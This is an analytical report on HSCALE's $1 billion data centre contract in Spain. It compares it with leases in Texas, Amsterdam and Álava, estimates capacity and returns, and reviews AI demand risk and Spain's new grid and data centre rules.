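HSCALE may also have changed the plan to suit its new customer. AQ Compute designed BCN1 for colocation, and Data Center Map still lists cages and partial cabinets there, which suit customers with a few racks of servers. A cloud company taking whole buildings would probably want different halls, cooling and security, and altering a building halfway through construction takes time. No public document shows that HSCALE changed the plan. Both this explanation and the first could be true, since HSCALE's page would be out of date either way.

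A third possibility is that the first building will open in late 2026 as planned and the customer will move into a later one. Baxtel's *Hscale* lists BCN1 as a multi-phase project with expansions through 2028. The size of the contract somewhat supports this possibility, because $1 billion of capex is far more than a 10 MW building should cost. But the customer could equally be taking the first building and several later ones, so the contract's size doesn't show which building the customer would occupy first.

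At DC Byte's average of five and a half quarters from the start of construction to live operation, HSCALE would need to have started a later building by about August 2026 to finish it by the end of 2027. If the Conesite application is HSCALE's, it covers only the first data building, and a second would presumably need another licence or an amendment. HSCALE may have dealt with this well in advance, but a 2027 opening leaves little room for another licensing wait like Conesite's.

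The last possibility is a third Spanish site that HSCALE hasn't listed. Bain's mention of Zaragoza in 2025 shows that the company has looked beyond Barcelona and Madrid, but Zaragoza would not usually be counted among Europe's largest metropolitan markets. HSCALE has also publicised new land elsewhere, announcing its second Milan campus in May 2026 before building had begun there, as Digitalisation World's *HSCALE commits over €2 billion to Milan region* reported.

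A secret third site would have to be much further along than Milan, since the site's first part is due in 2027. HSCALE could have bought a half-built campus from another developer, and the customer might have insisted on secrecy. Such a purchase would explain the 2027 date and the claim about size, but there is no positive evidence for it, and one of Spain's largest construction projects would have had to be sold unnoticed.

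HSCALE wrote of a single campus in one metropolitan area. Baxtel's summary of the announcement refers to capacity at HSCALE's "data centers in Spain", which could mean both BCN1 and MAD1, but the plural is probably loose wording. A new opening date on HSCALE's BCN1 page, or a licence application for a second building there, would be better evidence of which campus is involved than anything in the announcement.

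## Four comparable leases in Texas, Amsterdam and Álava

HSCALE published its contract's value but not its capacity or term. Other landlords have disclosed more about comparable projects. Giga Energy's lease in Texas is also worth $1 billion and has an unnamed American tenant. Pure DC's campus in Amsterdam has an unnamed hyperscale tenant and a budget close to HSCALE's. The property company Merlin's lease is in Spain, and the Spanish press has named the tenant. Ionic Digital's lease, also in Texas, is the least similar to HSCALE's, but it shows how much the rent depends on what the landlord supplies.

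| Landlord and place | Tenant | Capacity | Term | Contract value | Landlord's capex | Rent per kW-month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giga Energy, Texas | Unnamed AI cloud company | 60 MW | 10 years | $1 billion | Undisclosed | $139 |
| Ionic Digital, Texas | Nscale | 234 MW | 10.5 years | $1.95 billion | About $40 million, with no building | $66 |
| Pure DC, Amsterdam | Unnamed hyperscaler | 78 MW | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Over €1 billion | Undisclosed |
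| Merlin, Álava | Probably CoreWeave | 48 MW | Undisclosed | About €70 million a year | About €520 million | €122 |

The rents are calculations from published totals, and so are Merlin's yearly rent and capex.

### Giga Energy's Project Clay

Giga Energy develops AI data centres and makes large parts of them in its own factories. *Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that an American AI cloud provider has taken a ten-year lease on Project Clay, Giga's 60 MW site in Hunt County, Texas. Giga will own and operate the campus.

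The tenant is renting 60 MW (60,000 kW) for ten years (120 months), or 7.2 million kW-months. At $1 billion, that works out to about $139 per kW-month.

If the 60 MW is the site's total power and its PUE is 1.2, the IT load would be only 50 MW and the rent would be $167 per kW-month. It is also unclear whether the $1 billion covers only the use of the building or includes some running costs.

Property tax gives an idea of how much those costs could matter. Giga Energy's *Hunt County BT Gateway Data Center* describes what is almost certainly the same campus under another name, since the county, the 30-acre plot and the planned salaries match. Giga expects the campus to generate $7.2 million a year in tax revenue. If Giga paid all of that out of the rent, the tax would take $10 of the $139.

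Giga hasn't disclosed what the project will cost. At Cleary Gottlieb's range of $8 million to $14 million per MW, it would cost $480 million to $840 million. The tenant's $100 million a year would then give a gross yield of 12% to 21%. Gross yield is a year's rent divided by the landlord's capex, before running costs, interest and tax.

Construction began in July 2026, and Giga plans to finish in less than eight months, about half of DC Byte's average for the industry. Factory assembly should save time, and so should using spare capacity from the local utility, Farmers Electric. Bacudo gives a ready-for-service date in spring 2027, while Giga gives mid-2027 on its own page.

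### Ionic Digital's lease to Nscale

Ionic Digital took over the bitcoin-mining business of the bankrupt lender Celsius in 2024. In October 2025, it announced that Nscale, a British AI infrastructure company, would lease all 234 MW at its site in Ward County, West Texas, for ten years and about $2 billion, or about $71 per kW-month. Ionic Digital's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, gives more exact terms of 126 months and $1.95 billion, or about $66 per kW-month.

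That is less than half what Giga's tenant is paying. Part of the gap may come from the type of lease. Ionic's is triple net, so Nscale pays the running costs on top of its rent. These include substation maintenance, although Ionic manages the work. If Giga's lease isn't triple net, some of the $139 covers costs that Ionic's $66 doesn't.

But running costs can't explain most of the gap, because other triple-net leases have much higher rents. *Hut 8 Commercializes First Phase of 1 GW Beacon Point* (Joshi, 2026) describes a 15-year, $9.8 billion triple-net lease of 352 MW of IT load, also in Texas. That is about $155 per kW-month, more than Giga's tenant pays.

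Ionic's rent is low mainly because it provides only about 50 acres and access to power, and Nscale has to build the data centre itself. Data centre landlords more often supply at least a "powered shell", a building with electricity in which the tenant installs its own computers. Ionic expects to spend only about $40 million on the site in 2026 and the first half of 2027, including preparation for another 89 MW.

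By a rough calculation, the missing building is enough to explain the difference. A landlord who spends $8 million to $14 million per MW and wants a gross yield of 10% has to charge $67 to $117 per kW-month for the building alone. The gap between Giga's rent and Ionic's is $73, or about $60 if Ionic's 234 MW is total power, Giga's 60 MW is IT load and Nscale's campus has a PUE of 1.2.

The Hut 8 lease also shows why an average rent can mislead. The tenant can extend the lease three times, by five years each time, which would raise the contract value to $25.1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). The second 15 years would therefore bring in $15.3 billion, 56% more than the first 15. If the rent rises at a constant rate throughout, that rate is about 3% a year, and the first-year rent is about $125 per kW-month, compared with an average of $155 over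 the first 15 years.

Realty Income, a property investor whose own leases in Northern Virginia run for 15 to 20 years, calls annual increases like this customary for hyperscale data centres. If Giga's rent also rises by 3% a year, it starts at about $121 per kW-month. That is closer to its average rent than Hut 8's starting rent is to its own, because the increases have less time to build up over ten years.

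Ionic's lease has gone to plan so far. Ionic removed its bitcoin-mining machines from the site by December 2025, and Nscale's fixed monthly rent began on 1 August 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Ionic Revenue Rises 31% as AI Leasing Replaces Bitcoin Mining* (2026). Ionic had already reported $43.8 million of leasing revenue for the three months to June, probably because companies usually spread a lease's total income evenly over the time the tenant has the site. This accounting makes a landlord's reported revenue a poor guide to how much rent it has collected.

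In February 2026, Nscale committed to taking the extra 89 MW at the same price per MW if it becomes available, which would raise the contract value to about $2.6 billion. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, still has to approve the expansion, and Ionic owes no penalty if the power never arrives. The $1.95 billion is for power the site already has, so it is much more certain than the other $650 million.

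### Pure DC's campus in Amsterdam

Pure DC's announcements confirm the main figures in the press but don't give the rent or lease length. Pure DC (2025) says that it will invest more than €1 billion and that one hyperscale customer is leasing the entire 78 MW. Pure DC's *Pure Data Centres launches new Amsterdam data centre fully leased* (2025) describes three towers with 26 MW of data halls each. At the planned PUE of 1.2, the campus would draw about 94 MW, within its grid connection of 100 megavolt-amperes.

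Two other accounts contain errors. Clifford Chance (2025), which advised the seller of the site, describes a 100 MW data centre, probably mistaking the size of the grid connection for the data centre's capacity. *Pure DC Secures Hyperscale Customer for 78MW Facility* (Oladimeji, 2025) converts €1 billion to $877 million, but it was worth about £877 million. Verdict gives the correct figure of $1.17 billion. Together, the two errors would put the cost of the campus below $9 million per MW, when the correct figure is €12.8 million, or $15 million.

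That is slightly above the top of Cleary Gottlieb's range for an AI-ready building. The site may be part of the reason, because Pure DC is building 85-metre towers on less than six acres in a crowded port district. The full cost could be higher still, because the €1 billion that Pure DC says it will invest "to develop the site" may not include what it paid for the project. The budget may also leave out some of the electrical work, since the substation was already live when Pure DC announced the lease.

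Pure DC bought the project from the investment firm Tikehau Capital. Oladimeji quotes an announcement in which Pure DC's chief executive, Dawn Childs, mentions "previously distressed assets", but the version on Pure DC's website omits the phrase. The project may therefore have stalled under an earlier owner. If so, Pure DC could have bought the site cheaply, and its budget would be a less reliable guide to what a new campus costs.

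The lease is a pre-lease, although Pure DC described the announcement as the launch of a data centre. Work on the data halls was due to begin in January 2026 and finish in phases from 2028, according to Techzine's *Pure DC invests 1.2B to build Amsterdam’s largest data center*. The first phase would therefore take at least two years to build, compared with less than eight months for all of Project Clay. The difference is plausible, since Giga is putting up a prefabricated metal building on open land.

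According to Techzine, the 78 MW is equivalent to about 7% of the data centre capacity that opened in continental Europe in 2025. A lease of this size is large in Europe, though it would be unremarkable in Texas.

Pure DC has since borrowed against the project through a senior secured loan from the Japanese bank SMBC, according to the law firm White & Case. The loan gives SMBC a claim on the company's assets and the right to be repaid before other lenders. It also pays for the expansion of Pure DC's Dublin campus, so even knowing its size wouldn't tell us how much of the Amsterdam project is financed with debt.

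### Merlin's lease in Álava

Merlin is a listed Spanish company that mostly owns offices, warehouses and shopping centres. In February 2026, a year before delivery, it leased out all 48 MW of Arasur 02, a data centre it is building in Álava. Merlin calls this the largest data centre lease signed in Spain or Portugal.

Merlin's financial reports don't name the tenant, but it is probably CoreWeave, which was already Merlin's largest tenant. Economía Digital's *La inversión del gigante CoreWeave en los equipos* (2026) reports that CoreWeave expects to take possession of Bilbao's largest data centre on 20 December 2026. Merlin markets its Arasur campus as Bilbao, and the date fits because rent for the first 20 MW of Arasur 02 is due to start by January 2027. Rent for the other 28 MW should follow in June.

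The rent has to be calculated from totals in MERLIN Properties' *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Merlin had let 112 MW by early 2026 and expects €167 million a year from it once every tenant is paying. The 64 MW in its three earlier data centres account for €97 million of this, which leaves €70 million for the 48 MW at Arasur 02, or about €122 per kW-month. At Verdict's exchange rate from December 2025, this is about $142.

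Merlin's rent seems close to the $139 for Giga's Project Clay, but Merlin's figure is its starting rent, while Giga's is a ten-year average. If Giga's rent starts at $121, Merlin's is about 17% higher. Two leases aren't enough to show that Spain is more expensive than Texas, particularly since the landlords may be covering different running costs.

The lease's total value depends on its term, which Merlin hasn't published. At the end of 2025, before it signed this lease, Merlin's data centre leases had an average of 9.4 years left. At a flat rent, Merlin would receive €700 million over ten years or €1.05 billion over fifteen.

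Merlin gives a budget for Arasur 02 only as part of Phase II, a group of projects that total 254 MW and should cost €2.756 billion including land, or €10.9 million per MW. At that average, Arasur 02 would cost about €520 million, and its €70 million of rent would be a gross yield of 13.4%.

Merlin's target yield for the whole of Phase II is 14.4%. To reach it, the other buildings would have to earn about €132 per kW-month. Arasur 02's yield may be higher than 13.4%, because Phase II also includes sites in Madrid and Lisbon, where land probably costs more than in Álava.

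Applying the same yield to Amsterdam gives a rough estimate of the unknown rent there. If Pure DC spends €1 billion and earns 14.4% a year, its tenant pays about €154 per kW-month. At a 10% yield, the rent would be €107. The lower figure may be more accurate, since a landlord can accept a lower return from a financially stronger tenant, and most hyperscalers have much better credit ratings than CoreWeave.

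Data centres can be appraised at more than they cost to build, which explains why an office owner like Merlin would want to build them. By the end of 2025 Merlin had spent about €482 million on its three earlier data centres and had €132 million left to spend. Independent appraisers already valued them at €811 million. Those appraisals depend on assumptions about future rent, however, and most of the rent comes from one company.

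Merlin's shares fell in October 2026 because of doubts about CoreWeave, and the company tried to reassure the market, according to El Español's *Merlin intenta calmar al mercado tras sufrir en bolsa* (2026). CoreWeave accounted for 8.6% of Merlin's rents in the first half of the year, but Economía Digital's *Merlin admite que CoreWeave concentra el 80% de su negocio* (2026) put its share of the data centre business at 80%.

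The 8.6% will soon be out of date. It implies that CoreWeave pays Merlin about €50 million a year. If CoreWeave is also the tenant of Arasur 02, its annual payments will rise to about €120 million, or roughly 18% of Merlin's total rent if nothing else changes.

Merlin can take this risk more easily than a developer that borrows against a single lease. In mid-2026 it had an investment-grade credit rating and debts equal to only 24.5% of the value of its property, according to MERLIN Properties' *MERLIN increases total revenues and EBITDA by 11.7%* (2026). Most of its debt isn't secured on particular buildings, so its lenders rely on hundreds of tenants rather than one.

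By July 2026 Merlin had also let Arasur 01, another 48 MW building, eighteen months before it was due to start operating. This brought the total to 160 MW.

Merlin has had more trouble securing power than finding tenants. At Getafe, near Madrid, it let 18 MW in February 2026 but couldn't collect rent until the grid connection was complete, which it expected in the last quarter of the year. In November it suspended its plans for Arasur 04 and 05 because their electricity supply was uncertain. Economía Digital's *Merlin paraliza dos centros de datos tras el veto del País Vasco* (2026) links the decision to the Basque government's veto of solar projects by the energy company Solaria. Merlin is considering moving the capacity elsewhere in Spain.

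Merlin estimates that Spain's new data centre rules would require another €863 million of investment and reduce its return (García Villarejo, 2026, *Merlin pone precio al riesgo de los centros de datos*). That is almost a third of Phase II's budget, though it may also cover later buildings. The yields above don't include this cost.

### What the tenants spend on equipment

None of the landlords' budgets include the servers. Economía Digital reports that CoreWeave's equipment for the Bilbao data centre comes to €2 billion. If all of it is for Arasur 02, CoreWeave is spending nearly four times as much as Merlin, and their combined spending is about €2.5 billion.

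This may overstate the difference. Over 48 MW, €2 billion is about €42 million ($49 million) per MW. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for an AI training centre leaves only about $27 million per MW for equipment, and Cleary Gottlieb's figures imply even less. CoreWeave may be buying newer and more expensive chips than those estimates assume, or the €2 billion may also cover equipment in Arasur 03, a 22 MW building already operating on the same campus. Spread over both buildings, it would be about $33 million per MW, closer to Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate. The equipment would still cost about 2.7 times as much as the buildings.

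Both estimates are for AI computing. A data centre of ordinary cloud servers would probably have a lower ratio, because AI chips cost far more per watt. The ratio also changes over time, since a tenant may replace its servers two or three times during a 15-year lease while the landlord keeps the same building.

The difference in revenue is similar at Nscale's site in Texas. Nscale plans to install about 104,000 Nvidia GB300 chips there and another 12,600 in Portugal, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Wins $14B Microsoft AI Deal, Secures Texas Site* (2025). Microsoft will pay up to $14 billion for the computing. If the contract covers both sites and the money is split in proportion to the chips, Texas accounts for about 89% of it, or up to $12.5 billion. That is more than six times what Nscale will pay Ionic in rent, but Nscale also has to pay for the chips, the buildings and the electricity.

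## What the figures imply about size and return

HSCALE withheld the size of its campus, but the published contract value of over $1 billion suggests how much capacity the customer is renting, and the published capex of about $1 billion suggests how much HSCALE is building. Both calculations use prices from other projects, so the resulting capacities and returns are estimates.

### Size estimated from rent

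Dividing the contract value by the number of months, and then by the rent per kW-month, gives the capacity. Over 15 years, $1 billion rents about 40 MW at the $139 that Giga's tenant pays in Texas, or about 78 MW at Ionic's rounded rent of $71.

| Rent per kW-month | Estimate over 10 years | Estimate over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| $71 (Ionic, land and power only) | 117 MW | 78 MW |
| $139 (Giga) | 60 MW | 40 MW |
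| $147 (Merlin's first three data centres) | 57 MW | 38 MW |
| $155 (Hut 8) | 54 MW | 36 MW |

The estimates in the first row are almost certainly too high, because Ionic's rent doesn't pay for a building and HSCALE's has to.

The Merlin row, the only Spanish one, is based on a single year's rent of €97 million for 64 MW, converted at $1.16 to the euro. If that rent rose by 3% a year, it would average about $182 per kW per month over 15 years, and $1 billion would rent only 31 MW for that period.

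The contract value may also include electricity. At the average Spanish wholesale price in early 2026, a fully loaded data centre with a PUE of 1.2 would use about $45 of electricity per kW-month. If HSCALE counted that on top of a $139 rent, the 15-year estimate would fall from 40 MW to about 30 MW. But HSCALE said the contract was worth "over" $1 billion, and a value of $1.2 billion would raise every estimate by a fifth.

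Excluding Ionic, the customer is probably renting between 30 and 60 MW. The length of the contract accounts for most of that range.

### Size estimated from construction cost

HSCALE's capex of $1 billion is about €862 million at $1.16 to the euro. HSCALE's own project in Milan should be the best guide to how much capacity that buys. The company is investing over €2 billion there in two sites with 250 MW, and at that price $1 billion would build about 108 MW. AVAIO, an American developer, is spending €650 million on its 64 MW campus near Madrid, and at that price the same money would build 85 MW. At the cost per megawatt of Pure DC's Amsterdam campus, it would build 67 MW.

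These estimates aren't comparable yet, because developers don't all measure capacity the same way. For example, Echelon and Iberdrola plan to spend €2 billion on a project south of Madrid with 144 MW of IT load and a 230 MW grid connection, according to DLA Piper (2025). At that price, $1 billion builds 62 MW measured by IT load, or 99 MW measured by grid connection.

HSCALE's 250 MW in Milan is probably grid power. Digitalisation World calls it "total committed power capacity". BeBeez's *Bain-backed data center firm Hscale closes acquisition of another site outside Milan* (2026) lists one building of 48 MW at the first site and three totalling 120 MW at the second. Together they make 168 MW, close to the 165 MW of IT load HSCALE had planned for Milan. Baxtel's directory page *Hscale* lists a grid offer of 180 megavolt-amperes (MVA) for the second site, about what a developer might want for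 120 MW of servers plus cooling and some reserve.

The sources disagree on where the second Milan site is. BeBeez puts it in the east and Baxtel in the north, but HSCALE says both sites are in the north-west, so one of the listings could describe a different plot. If the 168 MW figure is right, Milan costs about €11.9 million per MW of IT load, and $1 billion would build about 72 MW at that rate.

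AVAIO's 64 MW is harder to interpret. AVAIO Digital (2025) describes it as 56.3 MW of power from Iberdrola on top of an initial 8 MW, which sounds like grid supply. The *Data Centers Iberian Region Snapshot* (2026) from the property firm Colliers counts the 64 MW as IT load, but the developer's description is better evidence. With a PUE between 1.2 and 1.5, the campus would have 43 to 54 MW of IT load, and $1 billion would build 57 to 71 MW at the same price per MW.

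The Amsterdam figure needs no correction because Pure DC's 78 MW is IT load, but the site was expensive to develop. w.media's *Pure Data Centres to invest €1 billion into 78 MW hyperscale DC* reports long negotiations over scarce land, strict permits and limited power.

Colliers also lists two projects in the Barcelona area. Ark is spending €600 million on 45 MW of IT load, and Submer plans to spend €1 billion on about 67 MW. Colliers may have calculated Submer's capacity from 100 MW of grid power, using the PUE of 1.5 that it assumes when a developer doesn't publish its IT load. With a PUE of 1.2, the same grid power would support 83 MW.

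| Project | Announced cost | Announced capacity | Estimate for $1 billion | Estimate in IT load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSCALE, Milan | Over €2 billion | 250 MW | 108 MW | 72 MW |
| AVAIO, Madrid | €650 million | 64 MW | 85 MW | 57–71 MW |
| Pure DC, Amsterdam | Over €1 billion | 78 MW | 67 MW | 67 MW |
| Ark, Barcelona | €600 million | 45 MW | 65 MW | 65 MW |
| Submer, Barcelona | €1 billion | 67 MW | 58 MW | 58–72 MW |
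| Merlin, Phase III | €4.5 billion | 412 MW | 79 MW | 79 MW |

The last row comes from The Corner's *Merlin Properties to invest €4.5 billion in third phase of data centres*, which calls the resulting €11 million per MW "quite typical". Merlin normally counts IT load, so its figure probably needs no correction.

Panattoni's project beside BCN1 looks much cheaper per megawatt, but the figures may not be comparable. Data Center Map's *Panattoni Barcelona Campus* gives a cost of about €300 million for a first phase of 42 MW. At that price, $1 billion would build 121 MW. However, Colliers counts only 60 MW of IT load in the whole project, while Panattoni has approval for 88 MW. If the same ratio applies to the first phase, $1 billion would build about 82 MW of IT load. Panattoni's price may also be for a simpler building that its tenant would have to finish.

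When their capacities are corrected to IT load, most of these projects suggest that HSCALE's capex would build between 57 and 79 MW, a much narrower range than the 67 to 108 MW suggested by the announced capacities of the first three projects.

### How the estimates fit the two sites

BCN1, the Barcelona campus that is the more likely location, has a planned IT load of 50 MW. That is within the range estimated from rent but slightly below the range estimated from construction cost. Spending $1 billion on 50 MW would cost €17.2 million per MW, more than any of the comparable projects.

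HSCALE may be paying more for cooling or for changes its customer wants, or it may have rounded the capex up. It may also be planning a larger campus than its website shows. Colliers names HSCALE among the operators expanding projects in Barcelona, though it still lists BCN1 at 50 MW. The site's 80 MVA of available power could support up to about 67 MW of servers at a PUE of 1.2, which happens to be the same as the Amsterdam estimate.

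The contract value fits BCN1 quite well, since renting all 50 MW for 12 years at Giga's rent would cost almost exactly $1 billion. This doesn't prove much, because other combinations of size, rent and term give the same total. But the customer can't be taking only the 10 MW under construction, because over 15 years that would mean a rent of $556 per kW-month, four times what Giga's tenant pays. If the contract is for BCN1, HSCALE still has to build most of the capacity it has sold, unless it has started more buildings without reporting them.

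MAD1, the planned campus near Madrid, is far too large to be built in full for $1 billion. At Milan's cost per MW, its 192 MW would cost about $2.7 billion, so $1 billion would pay for only five or six of its 16 phases. HSCALE could have signed a customer for those phases and given only their cost, but it attributed the $1 billion to "the project", which it described as a campus. The figures therefore fit BCN1 slightly better.

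### The return on the contract alone

If the customer paid $1 billion in equal amounts over 15 years, and HSCALE spent $1 billion to earn it, HSCALE would receive $67 million a year. That is a gross yield of 6.7%, before maintenance, insurance, tax or interest. Quartr's *MERLIN Properties SOCIMI (MRL) CMD 2026 summary* (2026) gives a projected gross yield of 14.7% for Merlin's Phase III, more than twice as high.

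The return looks worse after accounting for the timing of the payments. Discounted at 7% a year, the 15 payments are worth about $607 million on the day rent begins, and HSCALE would have spent most of the capex before then. Spread over ten years instead, the payments would be $100 million a year and worth about $702 million at the same discount rate. In both cases HSCALE would recover its spending in nominal terms but earn no return for the delay.

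Lenders would also object, because if HSCALE borrowed 70% of the capex at 6.5% over 15 years, its loan payments would be about $74 million a year, more than the rent. With a ten-year contract and a ten-year loan, the rent would exceed the loan payments by less than 3%. By comparison, the hypothetical 10 MW building used earlier to illustrate lending covered its loan payments 1.8 times.

An experienced investor like Bain is very unlikely to have agreed to this. HSCALE must expect income beyond the $1 billion, or the capex must pay for more than this customer's capacity.

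### What could close the gap

HSCALE's announcement best supports the idea that the capex covers a larger campus than the customer is renting, and that other tenants will rent the rest. HSCALE wrote that the agreement "anchors" the campus, and it attributed the capex to the whole project. The size estimates also support this idea, at least for a 15-year contract, because the customer would be renting about 40 MW at Giga's rent, while the capex would build about 67 MW at Amsterdam's cost.

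If HSCALE leased the remaining 27 MW at the same rent, its income would rise from $67 million to about $112 million a year, a gross yield of 11.2%. Over 15 years and discounted at 7%, that income would be worth about $1.02 billion, slightly more than the capex, and HSCALE would still own the buildings afterwards. The yield would be lower than Merlin's projected yield, but the investment would no longer look like a mistake, especially if the tenant has a strong credit rating.

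This explanation is weaker if the campus is BCN1. Only 50 MW is planned there, so a 40 MW customer would leave 10 MW for anyone else, and the yield would reach only about 8.3%. HSCALE would need a larger campus, a higher rent or a shorter contract to get a much higher yield.

Renewals could help, but HSCALE mentioned none. Their value depends heavily on the length of the first term. At $100 million a year, a ten-year tenant would have to stay for about eight more years before its payments, discounted at 7%, matched the capex. At $67 million a year, the payments would never match it, because they would be worth only $952 million even if the tenant stayed forever.

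The announcement doesn't mention annual rent increases either. If the $1 billion excludes them, increases of 3% a year on a starting rent of $67 million would bring the 15-year total to $1.24 billion, worth about $726 million when rent begins. If the $1 billion already includes those increases, the rent starts at only $54 million and the total is worth $585 million, less than with a flat rent.

HSCALE could also sell the building once the tenant has moved in, when a buyer would no longer face construction risk. But to break even on this contract alone, HSCALE would need a buyer to accept a gross yield of 6.7%. The appraisals of Merlin's first three data centres imply about 10%, after allowing for the money Merlin still had to spend on them. At that yield, $67 million of rent would be worth about $650 million.

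A buyer might accept a lower return if the tenant had a better credit rating than CoreWeave, Merlin's main data centre tenant. Bain will probably sell at some point, as investment firms like it usually do, but HSCALE did not mention a sale in its announcement.

The simplest possibility is that the contract is worth well over $1 billion. A gross yield of 10% over 15 years would require it to be worth $1.5 billion. But a company publicising its first large contract would presumably have used the bigger number, unless the customer objected.

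The framework for further projects in Europe, the Middle East and Africa may bring HSCALE more rent, but it doesn't close the gap, because HSCALE would have to pay for the additional buildings too.

### If demand for AI falls

Many of these calculations depend on cloud companies continuing to rent. At present they are renting, and MERLIN Properties (2026) expected to beat its target of leasing out 200 MW by the end of the year.

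This may not last. The research firm Gartner warns that expected revenue in 2030 would cover only 42% of what companies need to make their AI infrastructure pay, according to El Español's *La gran resaca de la inteligencia artificial* (2026). The article also cites warnings from the consultancy Bain & Company, which is separate from HSCALE's owner, Bain Capital.

HSCALE may be protected because its customer has already signed. If the contract is a firm lease, the customer bears the first loss when AI demand falls. Chávarri (2026), in *El otro boom de la IA*, reports that a bubble could mainly hurt unbuilt projects and data centres used to train models. HSCALE says its campus is well advanced and close to a large city, where a cloud company could also use it for ordinary business computing.

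HSCALE is safer than a developer with no tenant. Colliers says many developers in Spain and Portugal now start building before signing a customer, partly because the largest cloud companies have been slower to sign contracts. In a downturn, those developers would have empty buildings and loans to repay.

But if the rent is paid evenly over 15 years, the lease is worth $607 million against $1 billion of capex, so roughly 40% of the spending depends on income that HSCALE hasn't disclosed and may not have secured. If HSCALE is relying on other tenants for 27 MW, it is exposed to market rents and demand. Letting that space at 30% below Giga's rent would reduce the campus's gross yield from 11.2% to 9.8%, and leaving it empty would reduce it to 6.7%.

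Colliers expects developers in Barcelona to open 153 MW of IT load in 2027, in a market with only 42 MW in operation. Some of that capacity will open late, as is usual for such projects, and tenants have already taken part of it. Even so, any spare halls at BCN1 would open alongside a lot of competition.

Delay is the most immediate risk to the signed contract. Each month of delay would cost HSCALE about $5.6 million in lost rent, plus $3.8 million in interest if it had borrowed $700 million at 6.5%. Having a signed tenant doesn't prevent delays, as MERLIN Properties found at Getafe.

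A fall in demand would make delay more dangerous. A cloud company that is short of space will usually wait a few more months for a late building, but if it no longer needs the space, it has every reason to exercise any right to terminate.

The contract may also end early in other ways. If the tenant could leave without a fee after seven years of a 15-year contract, HSCALE would have collected only $467 million. The tenant could also run out of money, which is unlikely for Microsoft or Google but a real risk for a company that depends on AI. El Español lists CoreWeave's debt and Oracle's financial commitments among the reasons to fear a correction, and HSCALE's description of its customer could fit either company.

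Renewal is the most distant risk and the hardest to price. The first term would probably end in the late 2030s or early 2040s. Power and sites near large cities may still be scarce then, which would help HSCALE replace a customer that left. But if developers have built too much by then, the customer could stay and demand a lower rent.

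## Spain's rules on data centres and grid access

Spain changed the conditions for connecting data centres to the grid while HSCALE was building its campus. In March 2026, Royal Decree-law 7/2026 tightened the rules on getting and keeping a grid access permit. On 20 November the government approved Royal Decree 1032/2026, which requires large data centres to meet standards on renewable power, efficiency, water use and sensitive data. The standards apply to sites that have a permit but no connection yet, so HSCALE's campus may have to meet them even though it already has a customer.

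A decree-law has the same legal force as an act of parliament, but Congress has to confirm it within 30 days. A royal decree is a regulation, which ministers can approve or repeal without a vote in parliament. The courts can strike down a royal decree more easily than a decree-law.

### How Spain ran short of grid capacity

Data centres held permits for 15 GW by November, and developers had applied for another 20 GW. Alvy (2026) reports in *Los centros de datos en España tendrán que ser más eficientes* that 6 GW of the permits are for the national transmission grid and 9 GW are for local distribution networks. For comparison, Spain's highest electricity demand so far in 2026 was 41.6 GW.

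The government forecasts 3.5 to 4 GW of demand in 2030, which would leave at least 11 GW of the 15 GW of permitted capacity unused, and the excess is growing quickly. Vélez (2026) reports in *El Gobierno aprueba la regulación de los centros de datos* that data centres obtained 3 GW of that capacity in three months.

Unused permits are a problem because each one reserves capacity at a particular point on the grid. Suppose a substation can supply 100 MW and a developer has a permit for all of it. A factory that wants 20 MW has to go elsewhere or wait for a larger substation, even if the developer never builds anything.

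Developers have good reasons to ask for more grid capacity than they need. Land with a permit is worth much more than land without one, and a company may apply in several places hoping to build in only one. According to the law firm Andersen's *Medidas extraordinarias ante el contexto internacional* (2026), the March decree-law responded to a system that blocked grid capacity and slowed electrification.

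The decree-law also introduced a charge on unused permits, which makes waiting expensive. At a hypothetical rate of €1 per kW a month, an unused 60 MW permit would cost €720,000 a year. HSCALE could afford that while finishing a billion-dollar campus, but a developer with five such permits and no customers would probably give some up. However, a rich speculator can pay any such charge and keep its permits, and the charge also falls on serious developers whose buildings are late.

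### From the August draft to the final decree

The March decree-law also required the government to set standards for data centres in a separate royal decree. Ministers had already consulted on a very different version in the summer of 2025, according to the economist Rodríguez Rodríguez's *Una nota sobre las implicaciones del Proyecto de Real Decreto* (2026). They opened a new consultation under an urgent procedure on 27 August 2026, Europa Press reported in *El Gobierno lanza a audiencia pública el proyecto para exigir consumo energético* (2026).

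The Next Web's account implies that this consultation closed on 10 September, the day after HSCALE announced its contract. The date is plausible because it falls ten working days after the consultation opened, and urgent consultations in Spain can be as short as seven working days.

The government revised the draft in October and again before approving it. Several of the changes help developers.

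| Subject | August draft | Final decree |
|---|---|---|
| Size of site covered | Over 1 MW | Grid access of 10 MW or more |
| Renewable power | 80% of each hour's use, from new plants | Still 80%, with a five-year transition |
| Efficiency and water | Strictest European standards | Interim limits first |
| Disclosure | From 0.5 MW | Still from 0.5 MW |
| EU presence | Operator established in the EU | Staff and equipment in the EU for sensitive systems |
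| Data kept in Europe | Data on running the centre | Data in sensitive systems |

The higher size threshold exempts many small data centres but not HSCALE's. A developer can't stay under it by dividing a campus into small projects, because the decree counts sites with the same owner and location together, according to BOE sin paja's *España activa el nuevo marco de centros de datos* (2026), a digest of the official gazette. Even a single 10 MW building at BCN1 would exceed the threshold once its cooling is included.

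The renewable rule has two parts, hourly matching and additionality. Hourly matching requires renewable plants to generate at least 80% of a data centre's electricity in the same hour the data centre uses it. A surplus at noon therefore can't make up for a shortage at midnight, unless a battery stores it. Additionality requires 80% of the electricity to come from fairly new plants, so that data centres add to Spain's renewable supply instead of buying what other customers already use.

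To count as new, a power plant must normally have joined the grid no more than 36 months before the data centre opens. El Periódico de la Energía's *Así son los requisitos que deben cumplir los centros de datos* (2026) lists exceptions for solar plants, some biomass plants and older plants rebuilt with new equipment, but doesn't give the rule that applies to them. Storage, power generated on site and supply contracts of more than six years all count towards the total.

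Hourly matching will no longer apply once renewables supply more than 90% of Spain's electricity. That is probably a long way off, since Spain's climate law aims for at least 74% by 2030.

Sites must meet the interim efficiency limit, a PUE of 1.25, after two years of operation. The delay is sensible because a data centre is less efficient when it is partly empty. Suppose a site with 10 MW of servers uses another 2 MW for cooling and other overheads when full, and half of that overhead is constant. With only 3 MW of servers running, the overheads fall to 1.3 MW, but the PUE rises from 1.2 to 1.43.

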